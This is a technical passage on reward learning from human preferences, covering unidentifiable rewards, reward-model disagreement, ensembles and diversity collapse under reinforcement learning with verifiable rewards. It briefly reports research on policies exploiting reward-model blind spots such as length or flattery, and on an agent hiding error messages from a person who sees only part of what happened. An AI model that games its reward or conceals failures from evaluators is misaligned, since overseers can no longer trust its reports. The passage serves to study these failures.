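Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. They treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to the unlimited data the source would generate from it. An application, such as finding the best policy, is another function g of the reward function. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂, and the sets of indistinguishable reward functions are the ambiguity of the source. The application tolerates this ambiguity if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), because its result is then the same whichever compatible reward function training finds.

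The best-known harmless change to a reward function is potential shaping. Suppose an agent earns R(s, a, s′) when it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, and that each step's delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, as do those for every later state except the last. If Φ is zero at the end of the path, the total changes by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every path from that start. In a maze, one could add a bonus for each step towards the exit and subtract the same amount for each step away. This would change many individual rewards without changing the best route.

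Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare all possible fragments of behaviour, including single steps, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. If people compare only complete paths from a starting state, their choices leave two things undetermined: potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach. Neither affects the optimal policy in that environment.

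These results assume unlimited comparisons and people who make mistakes at exactly the rates that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The frequency of these mistakes reveals the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. For example, three outcomes could have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, or of 0, 9 and 10. A person who never erred would rank the outcomes identically in both cases. But an agent choosing between the middle outcome and an even gamble on the other two, which is worth 5 on average, should gamble in the first case and refuse in the second. Under the formula, people choose the middle outcome over the worst 73 per cent of the time in the first case and more than 99.9 per cent in the second, so their choices distinguish the two cases.

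However, the inferred gaps are only as accurate as the formula. If people's error rates follow a different curve, unlimited data will lead to a definite but wrong answer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this misspecification as a separate problem from ambiguity when inferring rewards from observed behaviour, and expect that no simple model of human behaviour will ever avoid it entirely.

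### A response that nobody compared

Real datasets contain only a few of the possible comparisons. Suppose people compare responses A and B many times and prefer A 75 per cent of the time, but never compare either with a third response, C. The odds of preferring A to B are 3 to 1, so r(A) − r(B) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so we can set r(B) = 0, which makes r(A) about 1.10. But r(C) does not appear in the loss, so every value of r(C) is optimal.

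These equally good reward functions lead to very different policies. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability and the KL coefficient is 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities in the ratio 3 : 1 : exp(r(C)).

| r(C) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 74.9% | 25.0% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.4% |

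More training on the same comparisons cannot distinguish between the rows, because the loss is identical in all of them. The rows correspond to the many ground states of a material. If the reward model were a lookup table with one adjustable number per response, training would never change r(C), which would keep the initial value set by the seed.

The example generalises to a graph in which each response to a prompt is a dot and a line joins any two responses that people have compared. The dots fall into connected components, groups in which every dot can be reached from every other along the lines. Adding up the differences along such a route gives each response's reward relative to the others in its component. No route links different components, so each component has its own free constant. With k components there are k free constants. One of them shifts all the rewards together and has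 no effect on the policy, and the other k − 1 control how the policy divides its probability among the components. Ten responses in four components, for example, have six determined differences and four free constants, three of which affect the policy. Further comparisons within these components, however many, would leave all four constants free, but three new pairs chosen to link the components, each compared often enough to estimate a frequency, would connect all ten responses.

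With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a language model has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and people typically compare a handful. A reward model can score the rest only because it uses the same parameters for every response. The simplest case is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ lists properties of the response, such as its length, and w gives the weight of each. A comparison of A with B constrains only w·(φ(A) − φ(B)). If the two responses in every compared pair have the same length, the comparisons don't constrain the weight on length, even though the policy may later write much longer responses. If the difference in accuracy between compared responses is always proportional to the difference in length, the comparisons determine only a combination of the two weights. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls this failure to separate the true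 reward from wrong alternatives "reward confusion", and cites evidence that reward models score responses higher for keywords, flattery or length regardless of quality.

### Small samples and unanimous choices

The estimate of r(A) − r(B) is also uncertain, but this uncertainty comes from the limited number of comparisons. The estimate of 1.10 has a standard error of 0.23 with 100 comparisons and 0.023 with 10,000. A hundred times as much data of the same kind lowers the entropy of this difference by ½ ln 100, or about 2.3 nats, and leaves the entropy of r(C) unchanged. Longer training reduces neither entropy. Once the reward model has fitted a sample that happened to favour A, further steps on that sample cannot correct the error, so small-sample error is not frozen disorder either.

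If A wins all n of its comparisons with B, no finite difference in reward minimizes the loss. The loss is n ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(A) − r(B), and it keeps falling as d grows. When gradient descent adjusts d directly, d grows roughly as the logarithm of the training time, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to d. With a KL coefficient of 1, that makes the optimal policy's odds of A over B ten times as high. This has no close parallel in physics, because the system has no ground state to reach and the result depends on when training stops.

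The same thing happens in any component that can be split into two groups where one group wins every comparison with the other, because raising all the winners' rewards together always lowers the loss. Many datasets record a single choice per pair, which makes every pair unanimous, so a table of rewards would diverge on them. A network may avoid this because its shared weights make some of the choices conflict, or because its developers stop training early or penalise large rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty on the sum of the two scores would not prevent the divergence, since scores of d/2 and −d/2 add up to zero for any d. It also does not resolve the ambiguity between components, because centring each compared pair near zero sets the level of each component by convention, without evidence about which component people prefer.

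If people really do choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, unanimity is a small-sample effect, because with enough comparisons somebody will eventually choose B.

### New environments and hidden events

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can be harmful in another. The rewards of steps that an agent can't reach matter only if a change makes those steps reachable. More surprisingly, Skalse and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour can also leave the rewards of reachable outcomes undetermined. Suppose a delivery van that takes a shortcut arrives early half the time and late half the time, with a reward of 1 + z for early and 1 − z for late. The average reward is 1 for every z, and the driver chooses a route based only on the average, so we cannot infer z by watching the driver.

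Suppose the roads improve slightly, so that the van arrives early 51 per cent of the time. The average becomes 1 + 0.02z, which is 3 if z is 100 and −1 if z is −100. The theorem applies to every action whose outcome probabilities change at all. For any average reward one chooses, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome and can be arbitrarily large. If z had to lie between −1 and 1, the average could shift by at most 0.02. The theorem also does not apply if people directly compare early arrivals with late ones, because their choices would determine z.

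Reinforcement learning on a language model changes the conditions in a similar way. People compare responses drawn from one distribution, and the policy then moves to another, perhaps with longer responses or formats that were rare in the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's responses. In the three-response example, an undetermined r(C) does little damage while the policy almost never produces C, but if r(C) is high, training pushes the policy to produce C more often.

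Hidden events add ambiguity that even a complete set of comparisons cannot remove. When a person sees only part of what happened, their choices determine only the average reward over the events they think possible. This can leave the differences between total rewards undetermined. *When Your AIs Deceive You* contrasts this with potential shaping, which changes the rewards of single steps but preserves those differences.

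The paper tested this with simulated people in four settings. Standard training, which assumes that the person sees everything, missed the optimal policy in all four. A version that used the correct model of the person's beliefs found it in three. In two of the settings, a software agent could suppress error messages while installing a program. Ambiguity was predicted on theoretical grounds to remain in these two, and the version with the correct model succeeded in only one of them, apparently by luck. In the other two, the agent could print an unnecessarily long log, and the person's choices did determine the totals. An accurate model of the person therefore corrects a mistaken inference from the choices, but it cannot supply information missing from them.

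### Reward models that agree on test data and disagree elsewhere

Eisenstein and colleagues ran an early large experiment on whether reward models trained on the same comparisons agree. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with different seeds. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per size and task. The models performed almost identically on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models predicted the preferred summary 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

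The reward models disagreed much more when picking the best of many responses. Given 16 candidate summaries, two of the largest reward models chose the same one 57 per cent of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40 per cent if they did not. Chance agreement would be 6 per cent, and some of the disagreements were presumably between summaries of nearly equal merit. When one model selected the best of 64, the average score it assigned rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with other pretraining seeds gave the same selections an average score of 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the model that made the selection. Agreement fell further during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

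The pretraining seed affects the reward model's starting point. If the comparisons had determined the scores of all these responses and training had run to its optimum, the starting point would not have mattered. The experiment does not show which condition failed, because the researchers kept each run's best checkpoint on validation data, which may have come well before the training loss reached its minimum.

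*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) extends the finding to models that developers use in practice. It reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of openly released language models, differ systematically in their values. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from the different base models with identical data and settings. The researchers also varied the source and quantity of the comparisons to see how far more data would reduce the bias, and they described the bias as durable.

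*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), another successor, kept Gemma-2B fixed and trained ten small output layers on top of it, each turning the same internal features into a score. On each of four test sets, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred response was above 3.8, a standard deviation of nearly 2. The score differences between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially across the layers. A different constant added to each layer's scores could harmlessly explain the spread in individual scores, but not the variation in the differences, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

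The design used by Banerjee and colleagues suggests that much of the disagreement came from unfinished training, although they attribute it to limited data and random optimisation. Each output layer had 2,048 weights and learned from about 66,000 comparisons, which should be enough to determine a single best setting. Because each layer computes a weighted sum of fixed features, its loss has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The ten layers were trained together on a summed loss, so they probably saw the same comparisons in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Training stopped after 2,060 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00001. The optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so few weights can have moved by more than about 0.02, which is comparable to the random values that such layers commonly start from. Longer training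 would probably have brought the layers closer together. If so, their disagreement was largely frozen disorder and is a poor measure of what the comparisons left undetermined.

### Removing ambiguity and hedging against it

Only new information removes ambiguity in the data. In the three-response example, repeated comparisons of C with either A or B would determine r(C). Developers can likewise collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a shift toward this practice and methods for choosing the most informative comparisons.

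Using varied environments can reduce ambiguity that no comparison within a single environment can resolve. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone, provided neither makes the other redundant. Most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguity in a fixed environment, so they recommend using several environments. In the delivery van example, suppose the driver's behaviour reveals an average reward of 1 on the old roads and v on the new ones. Then z = (v − 1)/0.02, so an error of 0.01 in v becomes an error of 0.5 in z. The method therefore works much better if the environments differ by more than one percentage point.

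Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, only hedge against the ambiguity. Eisenstein and colleagues used the average score of five reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with ordinary outputs. Summaries picked by a single reward model won 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members differed only in the seed of the final training stage, and to 90.0 per cent when the members also differed in pretraining seed.

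The ensembles could not correct mistakes that all their members shared. In the assistant task, about 8 per cent of the responses that people had compared were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Models with similar architectures may all extrapolate in the same direction far from the training data. Ten reward models could all give C a high score because it is long, and their agreement would look like confidence even though the comparisons do not constrain r(C) at all. *Preference learning in shades of gray* also concludes, from more recent work, that ensembles improve robustness but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit.

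Banerjee and colleagues used disagreement to make the policy more cautious, by penalising departures from the reference policy more heavily where the variance of the reward is high. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 in the ordinary way, using the ten output layers as the reward and a larger reward model as the judge. The share of policies that did worse than the reference fell from 29 to 5 per cent, with no significant difference in average reward. The benefit was smaller in some other tests. For one pairing of models, the share fell only from 48 to 41 per cent. The variance also includes disagreement over the harmless constant, so the method may penalise some responses more heavily for no reason.

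*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses worst-case optimisation, which considers every reward function that fits the feedback, rather than a sample of them, and chooses the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. In the paper's demonstration, a person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a simulated road, and the task is to estimate how strongly she prefers one way of driving to another. The true figure was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, were compatible with anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returned the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary compatible reward function could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback did not establish which way of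 driving Alice preferred, and only more feedback could narrow the range.

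## What a reward leaves undetermined in a policy, and how training settles it

Even a reward that nobody disputes can leave a policy undetermined. In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that gives a response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on these scores. If a map has several valid colourings, or several methods reach the one answer to a sum, even a verifier that makes no mistakes gives them all a reward of 1.

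### Every mixture of correct answers scores the same

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability that the policy answers correctly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates the consequence with five possible responses, labelled A to E here.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
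| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reference policy restricted to correct answers | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always answers A has an expected reward of 1, the highest possible, and so does any mixture of the three correct answers A, B and C, including one that gives each a probability of one third. The entropy of an optimal policy can therefore be anything from zero to ln 3, or 1.10 nats. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that every mixture of correct answers is likewise optimal for any number of correct answers.

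### The mixture that a KL penalty selects

Many training recipes also subtract the KL penalty. Write a(y) for the reference policy's probability of response y and q(y) for the probability under the policy in training. The objective is

F(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/a(y)).

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

F(q) = −β Σ q(y) ln[ q(y) / (a(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

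Let Z be the sum of a(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and let p(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is a probability distribution. Then

F(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖p).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For any β above zero, the penalty therefore removes the degeneracy and leaves the objective with exactly one best policy, p.

If the reference policy is correct with probability s, the best policy gives a correct answer the probability

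p(y) = a(y) / (s + (1 − s)e^(−1/β)).

As β goes to zero, the exponential vanishes and p(y) becomes a(y)/s. This is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model and writes p*. It is the closest always-correct policy to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of −ln s. In the example, s is 0.5, so the divergence is 0.69 nats.

The reference policy has an entropy of 1.57 nats. The entropy of the best policy is 1.54 nats at β = 1 and 1.13 at β = 0.25, and it levels off at 1.05, the entropy of (0.20, 0.44, 0.36), as β decreases further. The exponential of an entropy is an effective number of equally likely answers, which is about 2.9 at that limit. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) applies this measure to correct solutions.

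These 1.05 nats are strictly residual entropy. With −r as the energy and β as the temperature, p is the equilibrium distribution, and its entropy stays above zero as the temperature approaches zero. The tie is exact, unlike the near-ties in ice and spin ice. The main difference from a simple crystal is that the reference policy gives the ground states unequal probabilities.

A small change to the reward can break the tie. If A earns 1.01 instead of 1, perhaps because it is shorter, its odds against B rise by a factor of exp(0.01/β). That factor is only 1.1 at β = 0.1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.001. A learned reward model gives nearly every response a slightly different score, so the policy would normally converge to a single response as β approaches zero. Exact residual entropy therefore occurs mostly with verifiers and other coarse rewards.

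Letting β approach zero also differs from omitting the penalty. With any positive β, the penalty ranks the policies that are always correct and puts p* first. With β = 0, those policies all tie, so p* has no special status. Some recent recipes omit the penalty, including the one that Lochab and colleagues study.

The same β can also have very different effects on different models. For the best policy to be correct 90 per cent of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference policy is correct 10 per cent of the time and about 0.46 if it is correct half the time. Dymetman therefore recommends specifying the target accuracy rather than β.

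### When the model cannot represent that mixture

The derivation assumed that the policy can be any distribution. A real policy is a network with a fixed architecture, which may be unable to represent p*. The best policy it can represent may then be quite different from p*.

Suppose that training could produce either of two policies for the five responses. One keeps A, B and C in the proportions of p* but is correct only 93 per cent of the time. The other is correct 98 per cent of the time but gives C a probability of 0.88 and A and B 0.05 each, which amounts to 1.5 effective answers. The lopsided policy gains 0.05 in reward and incurs an extra penalty of 0.78β, so when β is below about 0.064, its small advantage in accuracy outweighs its large loss of variety and it scores higher on the objective.

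Dymetman thinks such an advantage is likely because a language model writes one token at a time. The model can reliably give one correct answer by learning only the next token at each point along a single path, but to reproduce p* it has to get the probabilities right at every branch, including branches where the correct choice depends on something much earlier. The argument is qualitative, and how badly this difficulty affects large language models is unknown.

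A small experiment illustrates the mechanism. Each response is a sequence of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The reference policy is correct about 35 per cent of the time, and p* has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. The policy being trained is a bigram model, which generates each symbol based only on the one before it, so the last symbol cannot depend directly on the first.

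Dymetman trained this model at a range of β values with exact gradients. At β = 0.5, its probability was still spread over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, 97 per cent of the probability was on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, 97 per cent was on 000 alone, and at β = 0.01 the model's entropy was 0.04 nats.

The bigram restriction explains only part of this. A bigram model chooses the last symbol from the middle one alone, so to be always correct it must use a single first symbol with each middle symbol. It can therefore use at most three of the nine correct sequences, which caps its entropy at ln 3. But the restriction doesn't force it to use only one. A policy spread over 000, 111 and 222 can be just as accurate as one that always produces 000, and it is closer to the reference policy. It therefore scores higher on the objective, which means gradient ascent had failed to find the best bigram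 policy.

Dymetman reports that a model with no bigram restriction, which can represent p* exactly, also collapsed when training began from the reference policy at a low β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. This resembles slow cooling, except that a glass cooled too fast keeps extra entropy, while the collapsed policies had too little.

### Why the leading answer pulls ahead

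To see how gradient ascent loses variety, take the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. The softmax formula converts the logits z into probabilities:

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k).

The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is then the gap between their logits, z_i − z_j. Let J be the policy's accuracy, and leave out the KL penalty. Raising z_i increases π_i and lowers every other probability in proportion, which gives

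∂J/∂z_i = π_i (r_i − J).

For a correct answer r_i is 1, so the gap between two correct answers grows at the rate

π_i (1 − J) − π_j (1 − J) = (π_i − π_j)(1 − J).

The two correct answers earn the same reward, but the more probable one gains more because each answer's update is multiplied by its probability. If their probabilities are equal, they stay equal. As accuracy J approaches 1, the factor 1 − J approaches zero and the gap between the answers grows more slowly. Late in training, 1 − J falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, so the gap keeps growing, but only logarithmically.

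Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this formula that holds for any rewards. They conclude that collapse is inevitable, whatever the regularisation. For correct answers with equal rewards, their theorem supports only the weaker claim that the probabilities do not drift if they start exactly equal, and otherwise may drift too slowly to collapse in any realistic run. The theorem also doesn't cover training with a KL penalty, which changes the objective.

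Language models usually learn from samples, not exact gradients. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known algorithm for RLVR, draws a group of responses to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers each response's probability. In a large group, a correct response has an advantage of √((1 − J)/J), which also goes to zero as accuracy approaches 1, but more slowly than 1 − J. The table compares the two for a pair of correct answers, one twice as probable as the other.

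| Accuracy | Probabilities of the two answers | Drift, exact gradient | Drift, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 90% | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| 99% | 0.66 and 0.33 | 0.0033 | 0.033 |

As accuracy rises from 60 to 99 per cent, the drift falls by a factor of 24 with the exact gradient but only by a factor of 5 with GRPO, so GRPO keeps separating the answers for longer. Once the policy is nearly always correct, the shrinking advantage slows the drift more than the widening gap speeds it up. Lochab and colleagues say that the drift accelerates as the gap widens, but they treat the advantage as constant.

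### How chance picks a winner

If several correct answers start with equal probability, the drift between them is zero and only chance can separate them. In a group of six correct responses drawn from three equally likely answers, the probability of getting exactly two of each is 12 per cent. In the other 88 per cent of groups, some answer appears more than twice, and the update raises its probability above the others, after which the drift favours that answer.

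Lochab and colleagues compare this to a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. In the urn, the expected proportions never change, and the actual proportions settle at a random mixture. The comparison understates the effect, because a softmax policy has the same random sampling but also drifts systematically towards whichever answer is ahead.

A test of this process used a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, trained with GRPO for 300 steps. It included five runs from each of three starting points. When the correct answers' probabilities began in the ratio 4:2:1 or the milder ratio 1.5:1.2:1, the policy collapsed onto the most probable one in every run. When they began equal, the policy still collapsed in all five runs, onto one answer three times and onto each of the other two once. Accuracy stayed high throughout.

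If every run starts by giving each of the three answers probability 1/3, training can convert within-run entropy into between-run entropy. At the start, the within-run entropy is ln 3 and the between-run entropy is zero. Because nothing in the set-up distinguishes the answers, their average probabilities over all possible runs stay at 1/3 each throughout training, so the total entropy stays at ln 3. If every run collapses completely onto one answer, the within-run entropy is zero and the between-run entropy is ln 3.

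From the 4 : 2 : 1 start, most of the entropy disappears instead. Entropy within each run falls from 0.96 nats to about 0.18. Almost no variation between runs makes up the difference, because the starting policy in effect determines the winner and the same answer wins every time. A real language model rarely gives two correct answers exactly the same probability, so we should expect many of its choices to repeat from one seed to the next, with chance mattering most where the starting probabilities are close.

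Answers that lose probability soon stop appearing in the samples. With eight responses per group, an answer with a probability of 1 per cent appears in about 8 per cent of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1 per cent in fewer than 1 per cent. An answer that does not appear earns no credit, while the others continue to gain probability. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible. A softmax probability never reaches zero, so a lucky draw could in principle lead training to raise the answer's probability again. Without a penalty or some other source of examples, though, nothing makes that likely.

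### Diversity collapse in language models

Researchers use "diversity collapse" for two effects in language models. One is the loss of variety among correct answers described above. The other is that pass@k (the chance that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct) falls while pass@1 (the accuracy of a single response) rises. A policy that always gives the same correct answer has lost all variety but has a pass@k of 100 per cent. When pass@k falls, the policy has stopped solving some problems that it used to solve occasionally.

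d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measure the variety directly. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem with many solutions, including graph colouring and short Python programs, and its verifier identifies which solution a response contains as well as whether it is correct. They draw pairs of correct responses to the same problem and record how often the solutions differ. For p* = (0.20, 0.44, 0.36) the figure would be 64 per cent.

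Qwen2.5-3B, an openly released language model, was trained with three RLVR methods on each of the five kinds of problem, using five seeds each time. The variety of its solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

Leading commercial models produce few different solutions to these problems. Across the seven that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested, the effective number of solutions was below 1.5, on problems with up to 355 solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, eight for each of 128 problems, but each set of eight contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. Different models settled on different solutions, so a mixture of responses from two models covered more of them. This difference between models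 does not measure between-run entropy, because the models differ in their data and design as well as their seeds. The tests also don't show how much variety each model had before reinforcement learning.

A language model also differs from a toy policy with one logit per answer because it shares weights across problems. Lochab and colleagues trained their language models on 10,000 problems for two passes, with eight responses per problem in each pass. That makes only 16 responses to any one problem, far too few for the feedback seen in 300 steps of the toy. Any strong collapse must come largely from the shared weights, because an update that makes a method more probable on one problem also makes it more probable on others.

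Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the fall in pass@k to training that continues on a problem after it is no longer needed. If one response in eight is correct, the chance of at least one success in 64 tries is already 99.98 per cent. Further training on that problem can hardly improve its pass@64, but it still concentrates probability on the responses that sampling favours. This fits the drift formula, because 1 − J is still 0.875 at that accuracy and the drift is far from slowing. Yuan and colleagues also caution that RLVR is biased against pass@k at high k, so a lower average does not prove that the model has learned nothing new.

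### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse or cause it?

Recent papers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it does, because the best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with a weak penalty and equal rewards the best policy is concentrated, regardless of the algorithm used to find it.

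The two results use different standards of collapse, but both follow from p(y) ∝ a(y) exp(r(y)/β). If the reference policy prefers one correct answer to another by 99 to 1, so does the best policy. Both answers keep a probability above zero, but the entropy is 0.06 nats and the effective number of answers is 1.06. The penalty preserves the reference policy's variety among correct answers but adds none. Dymetman's experiments concern a further loss of variety, which occurs when training falls short of even this target.

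Researchers also disagree about which direction of the KL divergence to use. The usual penalty is the reverse divergence, KL(q‖a). The forward divergence, KL(a‖q), averages over the reference policy's responses and becomes very large if the policy gives any of them almost no probability. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the collapse to the reverse divergence and propose alternatives. According to Dymetman, they found that the forward divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that both directions usually define concentrated targets, and that using either one naively fails.

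The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes the optimal policy from how fast training reaches it. With a forward penalty, the optimal policy is q(y) = βa(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. A verifier gives all correct answers the same reward, so their relative probabilities under the optimal policy match those in the reference policy, as with a reverse penalty.

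But the two penalties restore a lost answer at very different speeds. Suppose a softmax policy has settled on one correct answer, and the reference policy gave that answer and another correct one a probability of 0.1 each. If the other answer now has probability π, the reverse penalty raises its logit at a rate of about βπ ln(1/π), and the forward penalty at about β(0.1 − π). At π = 0.001, the rates are 0.007β and 0.1β. At one in a million, the reverse penalty's rate falls to 0.000014β, while the forward penalty's is still 0.1β. A policy trained with the reverse penalty can therefore remain collapsed for a very long time, even though a mixture would score higher on the objective. In that case, the policy lacks variety because training has not finished optimizing the objective.

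### Changing the objective to keep several answers

Developers can specify how a policy should divide its probability among correct answers instead of relying on the reference policy. Lochab and colleagues aim for an equal division. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), keeps the total credit that GRPO gives to the correct responses in a group but assigns more of it to the less probable ones. They compared UCPO with GRPO on three models and five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives averages over the benchmarks, in per cent.

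| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO improved pass@64 for all three models but lowered pass@1 by two points for the smallest. Its advantage over other remedies was much smaller, with the best of five rival methods coming within 0.8 points of its pass@64 for each model, although some of them lost more pass@1. The largest gain over GRPO on a single benchmark, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME competition, amounts to four problems out of 30. The measure closest to variety among correct solutions is the share of a solution's equations that do not appear in other correct solutions to the same problem. It rose from 0.182 to 0.215 on average.

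A plain bonus for entropy is less effective because it rewards wrong answers too. With an entropy coefficient of 0.25, the best policy for the 20-output toy example would give 9 per cent of its probability to the 17 wrong outputs. This share approaches zero only as the coefficient does, although Lochab and colleagues state that it is exactly zero once the coefficient falls below some threshold. The coefficient has to be far smaller where wrong responses vastly outnumber correct ones, as in ordinary text.

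Sinha and colleagues use inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. This cancels the factor π_i that gives the leading answer its advantage. With three equally good answers, each logit then changes at a rate of 1 − 3π_i, which returns every answer's probability to a third. They compared the method with GRPO, both with a KL penalty, on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known set of valid hypotheses. The share of valid hypotheses that the trained models found rose from 16 to 44 per cent for causal graphs, from 32 to 90 per cent for three-dimensional structures and from 10 to 61 per cent for logical rules.

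The method estimates probabilities by counting outcomes within a group, so it cannot reinforce an answer that never appears in that group. UCPO has the same weakness. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid it by storing one example of each correct solution when it first appears and continuing to train on all the stored examples equally. In their tests on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, this replay method beat eight alternatives, including UCPO, on both accuracy and variety. But replay uses an extra training update for each problem, and they compared it with UCPO on their own benchmark.

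These methods require deciding what counts as a different answer. In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, an agent could reach one goal by 35 paths and an equally good goal by 7. GRPO settled on the goal with more paths. With inverse probability scaling, the policy still reached both goals but used only a few of the paths to each. Dividing probability equally between the goals divides it very unequally between the paths, and the reward favours neither division. Lochab and colleagues defend equal division as more robust. If any one of three answers later stops working, a policy that divides its probability equally keeps two thirds of its accuracy, whereas p* in Dymetman's example could fall to 56 per cent and a collapsed policy to zero. KL regularisation instead keeps the reference policy's preferences, which may reflect useful knowledge, such as which method is less prone to error.

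### Can lost variety reduce accuracy?

In the toy models, collapse doesn't reduce accuracy, because the policy ends on a correct answer. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that collapse can eventually destroy accuracy in language models. They define a strategy as a group of responses that training updates strengthen or weaken together, and found that these groups roughly match recognisable solution methods. In their theory, common RLVR algorithms tend to concentrate on one strategy, but good accuracy over a varied set of problems needs several. This is consistent with the toy models if a method that works for one problem fails on others, and the shared weights lead the policy to use it on those problems too.

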